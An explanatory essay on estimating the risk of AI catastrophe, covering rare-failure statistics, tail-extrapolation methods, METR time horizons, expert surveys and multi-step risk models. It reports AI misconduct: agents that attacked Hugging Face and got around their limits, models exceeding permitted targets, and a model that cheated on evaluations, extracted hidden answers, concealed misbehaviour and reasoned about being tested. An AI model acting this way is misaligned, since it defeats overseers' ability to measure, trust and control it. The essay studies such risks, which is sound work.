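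Suppose one informative observation arrives each year and loses half its relevance every year. Then n is the total weight, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never exceeds 2, however long the record. With k = 1, the forecast is a Student-t with 2 degrees of freedom, and the chance of exceeding five times the sample scale is 1.9 per cent, compared with 0.027 per cent for ten observations at full weight.

Change can make the future safer than past data suggest. Old data on air crashes, for example, would greatly overstate the risk of flying today. AI could also become safer if developers learn from incidents faster than capabilities grow. But ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, expects new technology to make even more devastating weapons possible, and we can't tell from the record of weaker systems which effect will be larger.

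Survivorship causes a further bias. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who consults the record will find no such event, whether the annual risk was one in a million or one in ten. If the event is extinction and the earlier forecaster, who had a uniform prior and saw 20 quiet periods, takes her own survival as given, she learns nothing from those periods. Her estimate for the next one stays at 50 per cent instead of falling to 4.5. Philosophers disagree about whether she should take her survival as given. Freitas-Groff mentions that this selection may make natural dangers look smaller than they are relative to human-made ones.

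The bias applies only to events that leave no observers. People would have noticed an AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, so the absence of one is evidence, though only about the systems that have existed so far. For natural dangers, humans can partly avoid the bias by studying the fossils of other species that went extinct. No such record exists for AI, since no other species is known to have built it. Future data on AI can include more years without a disaster, or smaller disasters, but humans will never be able to record their own extinction.

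## Estimating rare AI behaviour from small samples

A developer can run a model thousands of times and count how often it does something harmful, whereas nobody can rerun history to count how often AI causes a disaster. If the model does nothing harmful in N independent runs, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that its rate of harmful behaviour is below about 3/N.

If a model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of N clean runs is (1−p)^N. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on p is about 1 per cent, because a model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The clean runs set no lower limit, so the true rate could be 0.9 per cent, one in a billion or zero.

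After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. Twenty runs without a failure would be enough to show an improvement, since a model with a 48 per cent failure rate would pass 20 in a row only about twice in a million attempts. But they would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent, and 3,000 such runs with a rate as high as 0.1 per cent.

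Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rates that low still matter, because people send language models billions of queries a day. A model that fails once in a million queries would almost certainly pass a test of 300 queries and then fail about 1,000 times in a billion. Ruling out failure rates above one in a billion would take 3 billion queries without a failure.

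### When a clean run counts for less

The rule treats every run as independent evidence. Suppose 300 runs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model either passes all ten attempts at a task or fails all ten. The developer then has only 30 independent observations, and the limit is about 10 per cent.

Clean runs also bound the probability of a harmful answer only for the kind of query tested. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was about 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording. No realistic number of clean runs on the original wording would have revealed the risk from the rewording.

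More test runs don't help if a model always recognises a test and behaves well in it. Such a model will pass every run whatever it does elsewhere, so 3 million clean runs are no more informative than three. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

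### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Extreme value theory, which studies the largest value in a sample, can go beyond the rule of three. As the sample grows, the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, can converge to only one of three forms. One comes from power-law tails and another from certain distributions with an upper limit. The third, the Gumbel distribution, comes from many tails that fall faster than a power law, including those of the exponential and normal distributions.

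A forecaster can therefore fit a tail to the largest values she has seen without modelling the smaller ones. Each tenfold increase in the number of mornings should add a fixed number of minutes to the commuter's longest delay if long delays have an exponential tail, or multiply it by a fixed factor if they have a power-law tail. That factor is about 2.2 for an exponent of 3.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI models. (The lead author is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not the economist who modelled extinction risk.) A set of harmless answers gives a forecaster nothing to extrapolate from, so the paper estimates the probability that each query produces a harmful answer. In a single run, a query with a 1 in 100 chance of producing a harmful answer will usually look as safe as one with a 1 in a million chance, even though it is 10,000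 times as likely to produce one.

They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, that share forms a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest scores and extend to higher ones. If the highest p expected among the queries is written as 10^(−c), the line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies c by the same fraction.

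Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10^(−8) probability of producing the harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10^(−6) probability, so c has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The method predicts that c will fall by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 for 10,000, 3.4 for 100,000 and 2.5 for a million. The riskiest query in a million would then produce the harmful answer about once in 340 attempts.

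To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for two Claude models and their underlying base models. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing harmful information. They could calculate this probability without sampling any answers.

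The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72 per cent of the time. For predictions from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86 per cent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. In many of those misses, both the forecast and the actual probability may have been tiny, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the actual figure 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

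Jones and colleagues also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under various instructions. When no instructions in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the rival method. The advantage is modest, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act.

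The method assumes an exponential tail for the score, which is thin in Weitzman's sense. The probability itself can't exceed 1, so its distribution would be thin-tailed even if the score's were not. The power law that Jones and colleagues report relates the logarithm of the highest probability to the number of queries, and doesn't describe the size of the harm.

Their results don't establish that the exponential tail is correct. The rival method uses a different tail, but it also fits the whole sample instead of the ten highest scores, and either difference could explain why it did worse. If the scores had a power-law tail, the riskiest queries would become almost certain to produce the behaviour much sooner than the method predicts. Jones and colleagues leave it to later work to test which of the three forms fits best. They also didn't test what happens when users change the kind of query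 they send, as attackers would.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues address one weakness of that work, its reliance on a fixed sentence. They aim to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, which normally requires a great many samples. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95 per cent chance that 500 samples will contain no harmful answer. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.6 per cent, sixty times the true probability.

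One method is to alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, sample from this unsafe copy, and correct for the change. If a particular harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

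Testing a model on one answer per request can make it look much safer than it is. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when Angell and colleagues took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the highest probability among the other 70 per cent, and reported accurate predictions. This test was easier than it sounds because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated up to 900-fold. If the split was random across rewordings, nearly every request in the second group also had another version in the first, which would have made prediction easier still. The method also needs access to a model's weights, and they tried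 it only on fairly small models that answer once without extended reasoning.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that requires only a model's answers. RareTrap keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, searches for similar prompts that produce even more extreme ones, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 runs.

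RareTrap estimates the probability that an answer exceeds a given severity, measured by its length or how much it repeats itself. Such answers waste computing power, but their probability is not the probability of extreme losses that Weitzman's argument concerns. The prompts are also artificial, and the estimated probability changes with the model used to construct them. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates for real use.

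### Few tasks at the top of the scale

METR also has little data at the top of its scale for AI capability. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent.

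If a model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond them. Suppose a model succeeds at 90 per cent of one-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks are 20 that take eight hours. The table uses METR's kind of curve, in which the log odds of success fall linearly with the log of task length.

| Eight-hour tasks completed | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 14 of 20 | 30 hours |
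| 16 of 20 | 280 hours |
| 17 of 20 | about 19,500 hours |

One extra success raises the estimate from 280 hours to about 19,500, because the curve becomes nearly flat and reaches 50 per cent only at a much longer task length. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that METR, where she works, has often had to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

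GPT-5.6 Sol was also harder to evaluate because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR reported three estimates, which differ only in how METR treated the cheating.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
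| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 880 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | – | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may understate what the model could have done honestly. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks needed to locate the end of the curve. It may also bias the estimate upwards, if the model cheated mostly on tasks it would otherwise have failed. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

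The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, but an interval gives only two quantiles, which can't show whether the tail is fat. Its width also depends on the scoring, since counting the discarded runs as failures lowers the upper end to 40 hours for the same model. METR also judged, from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. Anyone who took that into account would give very little probability to a horizon of thousands of hours.

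The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, as METR did in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks should help locate the end of the curve, though the times people would need for them are still estimates.

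Test results also differ from performance at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents independently completed 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours should complete more than half of METR's tasks of that length. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks differ, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from company data that the gap is large and growing.

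None of these figures measures harm, and hours are not a uniform measure of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

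### How often and how bad

Tests in which a behaviour never appears can put an upper limit on how often it happens, but not on how much harm it does each time. Suppose 3 million test runs without a failure show that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, and people use the model a billion times a year. There could be up to 1,000 failures a year. If none can cost more than 1,000 dollars, the expected loss is at most a million dollars a year. But if one failure in 1,000 costs a trillion dollars, the same test results are consistent with an expected loss of a trillion dollars a year.

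Tests that find failures often don't record how severe they are. Angell and colleagues classify each answer as harmful or not, so an insult and usable instructions for a bomb count equally. A finer scale would help, but most of the failures would probably be minor, and a forecaster would again have to infer how severe the worst failure could be from a sample that doesn't contain it.

An upper limit on a system's failure rate also limits the chance of catastrophe, because catastrophic failures are included in that rate. But keeping the chance of even one failure in a billion uses below 1 per cent requires a failure rate below one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 billion runs without a failure.

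Developers can sometimes limit the harm instead. An agent that can spend only the 100 dollars in its account can't lose more than that, however often it makes a bad purchase. This kind of limit works without an estimate of how often the agent fails, but only if the agent can't get around it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their limits.

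## Disagreement among experts about the probability of catastrophe

Most published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe come from asking people, because safety tests and incident records don't provide such a probability. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

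### What AI researchers answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The question sets no deadline and counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so neither figure estimates the chance of extinction this century.

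The wording of survey questions affects the answers. AI Impacts asked researchers about extreme outcomes in four ways, and its *FAQ* gives a median of 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. The question with the higher median asked about catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe from AI in general. Different researchers answered the general and specific questions, so no one gave inconsistent answers, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome look more likely.

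AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. About 10 per cent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies.

| Survey and question | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
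| 2023, general wording (1,321 answers) | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024, general wording | 10% | 18.3% |
| December 2024, three wordings combined (1,489 answers) | 10% | 18.2% |

The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few different answers can make the median jump. In the combined 2024 results, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If two in every hundred had answered 5 per cent instead of 10, the median would have been below 10 per cent, but the mean would have been only 0.1 points lower. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers became much more worried.

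The low response rate is a larger problem. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered 1 per cent, the mean for the whole group would be below 3 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, but the replies alone can't rule it out. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruited from. The answers also predate the Hugging Face attack by a year and a half.

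Answers can vary greatly between audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent and the mean was 50.5 per cent. Respondents had chosen to attend, and the question specified "unimpeded" AI development, so the result is weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

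### Why the mean is above the median

The survey means are well above the medians because most answers are low and a minority are much higher. In a fat-tailed distribution, rare and very large values can also pull the mean far above the median, but the survey answers can't have a fat tail because they are probabilities, which can't exceed 100 per cent. With a median of 10 per cent, the mean can be at most 55 per cent, even if half of the researchers are certain of catastrophe.

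The most worried quarter of researchers accounts for at least half of the mean estimate. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 per cent. The mean was 18.2 per cent, so the top quarter's answers must have averaged between 37 and 62 per cent.

The skew describes how researchers differ from one another, not how unsure each of them is. If every researcher answered 18 per cent but had almost no confidence in the figure, the survey would show no disagreement, although everyone was very unsure. If 18 per cent of researchers were certain of catastrophe and the rest were certain that it wouldn't happen, the mean would be the same and nobody would be unsure. One researcher's answer of 80 per cent doesn't show whether another who answers 1 per cent has any doubts.

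Many researchers see a wide range of possible futures. In 2023, 48 per cent of those who thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones. These answers show some of the uncertainty in individual researchers' views, because each person considered several outcomes possible.

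Some of the disagreement may also come from different assumptions about regulation. A reader of Hanania's article suggested that optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict AI. Suppose a researcher thinks catastrophe has a 25 per cent chance without regulation and a 1 per cent chance with it, and that regulation is 80 per cent likely. Her overall estimate is 5.8 per cent. A colleague who shares these beliefs but takes the question to be about unregulated AI will answer 25 per cent.

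### A disagreement that discussion did not remove

After running a large forecasting tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. It organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on the question that divides them. The participants were specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.1 per cent and the concerned group's was about 25 per cent, and neither group changed its estimate much.

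The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute found moderate evidence against several simple explanations for the lasting disagreement: too little engagement, weak participants, and failure to understand the other side's arguments.

Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 0.1 per cent means odds of 1 to 999 and 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence 333 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't to move from 0.1 to 25 per cent. The participants had access to the same published evidence, so most of that factor presumably comes from how they interpreted it or from what they believed beforehand.

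Waiting won't quickly show which group is right, unless events short of catastrophe help to distinguish the two views. If each group spreads its risk evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the concerned group puts the probability of ten years without a catastrophe at 96 per cent, and the sceptics put it at almost 100 per cent. Someone who initially thinks each group is equally likely to be right should therefore still give the concerned group a 49 per cent chance of being right after ten years without a catastrophe.

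### Three ways to combine 0.1 and 25 per cent

A government may need a single figure even when experts disagree. Three common ways to combine their probabilities are the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product) and the geometric mean of odds.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1% + 25%)/2 | 12.6% |
| Geometric mean | √(0.001 × 0.25) | 1.6% |
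| Geometric mean of odds | √(1/999 × 1/3), converted back to a probability | 1.8% |

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if one of the two groups is right and nobody knows which. With equal trust in each, the probability of catastrophe is the average of 0.1 per cent and 25 per cent, or 12.55 per cent. Almost all of this comes from the concerned group's estimate. If the sceptics lowered theirs to one in a billion, the mean would fall only to about 12.5 per cent.

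The geometric mean treats the figures as two rough measurements of the same probability, with errors as likely to multiply it by ten as to divide it by ten. However, its results for catastrophe and for avoiding catastrophe do not add up to 100 per cent. The groups' probabilities of avoiding catastrophe are 99.9 and 75 per cent, which have a geometric mean of 86.6 per cent. Adding the 1.6 per cent for catastrophe gives only 88 per cent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead removes this inconsistency, giving 1.8 per cent for catastrophe and 98.2 per cent for avoiding it.

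The geometric mean of odds also gives the same answer whether the groups' estimates are combined before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose both groups learn something that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their probabilities rise to 1 and 77 per cent, and the combined probability rises to 15 per cent in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 59 per cent if the estimates are combined first and 39 per cent if they are combined afterwards.

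The arithmetic mean appears inconsistent here only because the 39 per cent still gives both groups equal weight after the new evidence. The concerned group had thought that evidence about 3.2 times as likely as the sceptics had, so someone who believes that one of the groups is right should now give the concerned group 3.2 times as much weight. The weighted mean is then 59 per cent, and the inconsistency disappears.

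Answers of zero cause trouble for both geometric rules. If one expert in a hundred says that catastrophe is impossible, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others think. If another says it is certain, the geometric mean of odds is undefined. Such answers do occur in practice. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. An analyst can replace zero with a small number, but the choice affects the result. For example, if one expert answers zero and another answers 25 per cent, the geometric mean of odds gives 5.5 per cent when the zero is replaced by 1 per cent, and 0.6 per cent when it is replaced by 0.01 per cent.

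All three rules produce a figure between the lowest and highest estimates, which is sensible if the experts have the same evidence. But suppose two experts both start at 1 per cent, and each finds separate evidence that raises her estimate to 5 per cent. Someone who knows both pieces of evidence should estimate about 22 per cent, because they reinforce each other.

The opposite mistake is to count one piece of evidence many times. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 language models to AI Impacts' question, and cautions that they probably reflect training data, which includes published surveys of experts. Treating the models as 241 further experts would give more weight to a figure near 10 per cent without adding evidence. The same problem arises, in a milder form, with human experts who have read the same few arguments.

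For the sceptics and the concerned group, the arithmetic mean seems a better starting point than the geometric mean of odds. The two groups hold different views of how AI will develop, and there is little reason to think the truth lies near the middle of their estimates on a logarithmic scale. But weighting the groups equally is also a choice. If the concerned group gets only 7 per cent of the weight, the arithmetic mean falls to 1.8 per cent, the same as the geometric mean of odds. Anyone who prefers the lower figure could defend it by explaining why the sceptics deserve so much more trust.

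### Multiplying uncertain steps

Instead of asking only for an overall probability, one can ask for the probability of each step in an argument. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the danger that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six steps and gave a probability for each, assuming that the previous ones had occurred:

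1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic position (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways (65 per cent).
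5. This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered (40 per cent).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10 per cent.

Froolow, whose background is in health economics, adapted this model in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). He surveyed 42 people from the community concerned with AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His version has no deadline and assumes that somebody has invented artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also adds a step to exclude catastrophes that somebody deliberately orders an AGI to cause.

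| Step, assuming that the ones above it occur | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| Strong incentives exist to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
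| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the averages | 18.7% |

When Froolow asked the respondents directly for the probability of an out-of-control AGI causing a catastrophe, the average was 23.2 per cent. He then ran 5,000 simulations. For each step in a simulation, he picked a respondent's answer at random, so one simulation might combine an optimist's view of incentives with a pessimist's view of alignment. He then multiplied the answers. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, while about one in twenty was 50 per cent or more. His headline figure, 1.6 per cent, is the geometric mean of odds across all the simulations.

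A smaller model with four steps shows why most of the results are low. Suppose the answer for each step is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent.

| Steps with an answer of 10% | Share of simulations | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 16 | 66% |
| One | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| Two | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| Four | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

The four steps each average 50 per cent, so the product of the averages is 6.25 per cent, but 11 of every 16 simulations give less than 1 per cent. Changing one answer from 50 to 10 per cent divides the product by five, while changing it from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies the product by only 1.8, so a high answer can't make up for a low one. About two-thirds of the average comes from the single combination in which every answer is high.

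### Does the risk fall to 1.6 per cent?

Froolow presents the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent as the effect of taking uncertainty into account, but it comes from summarising his simulated probabilities with a geometric mean. Because he drew the answers to the steps independently, the arithmetic mean of those probabilities should still be about 18.7 per cent, apart from a small effect of replacing answers of 0 and 100 per cent with 1 and 99.

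Using the geometric mean of odds is hard to justify if the simulations represent possible worlds, one of which is ours. Suppose 1,000 civilisations build AGI, and half face a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe while the other half face a 25 per cent risk. We should expect about 126 catastrophes, which matches the arithmetic mean, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 18. For a single event, only the arithmetic mean of the possible probabilities matters.

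Froolow took his method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who applied it in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when many calculations suggest there should be plenty. He borrows an illustration from Scott Alexander. If God flips a coin to decide between ten billion alien civilisations and none, the average is five billion, but there is a 50 per cent chance that there are none. The average is misleading there because it is a number of civilisations, and the question is whether there are any. Froolow's model, however, already produces the probability of AI catastrophe. If a coin flip made catastrophe either certain or impossible, the average of the two, 50 per cent, would be its probability.

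Froolow anticipated some of this. He accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6 per cent represents fair betting odds, and says that the spread of results matters more than any summary of them. He adds that the few high-risk worlds pull up the simple mean. These are good reasons to show the whole distribution, but they don't support his conclusion that the community's best estimate is around or below 3 per cent.

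Drawing the answers independently raises a separate problem. Each of Froolow's questions assumes that the earlier steps have occurred, which accounts for links between the events but not between people's answers. Someone who thinks AI is hard to control may give high probabilities at several steps, and drawing each answer from a different person loses that pattern.

Suppose two of the 42 respondents answer 1 per cent at all six steps, and nobody else gives such low answers. They make up about 5 per cent of the respondents, but 25 per cent of the simulations would include at least one of their answers, which is enough to keep the product at or below 1 per cent. Many of the low-risk worlds may therefore be combinations that few or no respondents believe in.

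Linking the answers would raise the average risk, as linking the steps does in Growiec and Prettner's formula. In the four-step model, the average rises from 6.25 to 33 per cent if the answers are either all 10 or all 90 per cent, while the geometric mean of odds rises only from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. The objection therefore matters a good deal for the mean and for the share of low-risk worlds, but correcting it might not change Froolow's headline figure much. His survey provides slight evidence of such links, since the direct answers averaged more than the product of the steps, although people may simply answer the two kinds of question differently.

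Froolow discusses correlation only when describing a check on his results, in which he multiplied the odds in Carlsmith's and ten reviewers' estimates by 1.5. He acknowledged that this would break any correlation Carlsmith had intended. In both this check and a version limited to self-described experts, 35 to 40 per cent of worlds had a probability of catastrophe below 3 per cent, compared with about half in the main analysis. Both use the same independent draws as the main analysis, so they can't show how much those draws affect the results.

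The structure of the model may matter most. The model assumes that catastrophe happens only if every step occurs, so each extra uncertain step lowers the estimate. If avoiding catastrophe instead required four things to go right, each with a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent, the same method would put the risk above 99 per cent in 11 of every 16 simulations. There may also be several routes to catastrophe. Three independent routes, each with a probability of 18.7 per cent, would give a combined probability of 46 per cent.

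Froolow's model excludes cases where somebody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task, which lowers its estimate without making anyone safer. Without this step, the product of the average answers would be 30 per cent. Froolow excluded these cases because he was answering a question about out-of-control AGI, and he notes that they could also kill most people. His "low-risk" worlds can therefore include some where deliberate misuse is very likely.

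He acknowledges that his result depends on his model's structure. He considers the objection that an analyst could make the risk as low as she liked by adding steps, such as requiring that the universe still exists. He also mentions a more serious criticism of the work on the Fermi paradox, that its equation leaves out life arising anywhere except on planets. He left uncertainty about the model's structure to a further essay, which he expected to reach more conventional conclusions. He thought that only an expert on AI risk could take that essay beyond surface-level insight.

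Froolow's advice on research is easier to accept than his estimate. If the true risk is either very low or very high, finding out which could be very valuable, and he suggests studying whether humanity could stop a misaligned AGI with access to substantial resources. The self-described experts put the chance of such an AGI disempowering humanity at 75.9 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent for all respondents. Froolow thinks this difference explains almost all of the gap between the experts' overall figure of 29.6 per cent and the full group's 18.7 per cent. However, substituting only the experts' answer to that question raises the full group's figure to 24.9 per cent, which closes a little over half of the gap.

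Survey respondents could give only a single number for each step, not a distribution. Some told Froolow that one number misrepresented their view, because they considered two quite different values plausible. He used the differences between respondents to represent uncertainty about each step, but those differences can't show how unsure any one respondent was.

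## Whether experts' forecasts of open-ended harm have fat tails

Those surveys asked each expert for a single probability of catastrophe, so they can't show whether experts expect harm to be fat-tailed. The same person would have to give probabilities for losses of increasing size. Suppose three forecasters each give an 8 per cent chance to an AI event that kills more than a million people, and a 4 per cent chance to one that kills more than 10 million.

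| How the forecaster thinks deaths are distributed | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 100 million | Over 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Exponential | 8% | 4% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| Any event that kills over 10 million kills everyone | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Under the power law, the probability halves with every tenfold increase in deaths, while under the exponential it halves with every extra 9 million. It takes a third answer to tell the forecasters apart, and all three must come from the same person, because a group's answers also reflect how much its members disagree.

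### Five levels of climate damage

In 2016, for *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018), Pindyck emailed 6,833 people who had written highly cited work on climate change. He asked for the probability that, without further steps to cut emissions, climate change would lower world GDP in 50 years by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. About 1,000 people replied. Roughly 600 gave usable answers, and 534 remained after he dropped outliers.

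Like Weitzman, he converted each loss z into −ln(1−z), which has no upper limit. A 20 per cent loss becomes 0.22, a 50 per cent loss 0.69 and a 99 per cent loss 4.6. He then fitted several curves to the answers by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the stated probabilities. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that a curve accounts for.

He used the curves to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. His version divides the benefit of ruling out losses of 20 per cent or more by the emission cuts needed to do so. The loss probabilities in the table follow from the parameters he reports for the whole group.

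| Curve | Tail | R² | Loss of 20% or more | 50% or more | 90% or more | Social cost of carbon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamma | thin | 0.37 | 26% | 2.9% | 0.003% | $209 |
| Lognormal | fat, but no power law | 0.38 | 26% | 7.9% | 1.3% | $278 |
| Fréchet | power law, exponent 0.78 | 0.38 | 26% | 12% | 4.8% | $295 |

Pindyck concludes that fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves fit the answers equally well. But the probabilities they give for losing half of GDP, which he asked about, differ by a factor of four, and those for losing 90 per cent, which he didn't ask about, differ by a factor of about 1,600. The fourfold difference has little effect on R², because least squares gives a gap between 3 and 12 per cent the same weight as one between 50 and 59. The equal fits are therefore partly a result of the method, and if small probabilities had been given more weight, one type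 of curve might have fit better than the other.

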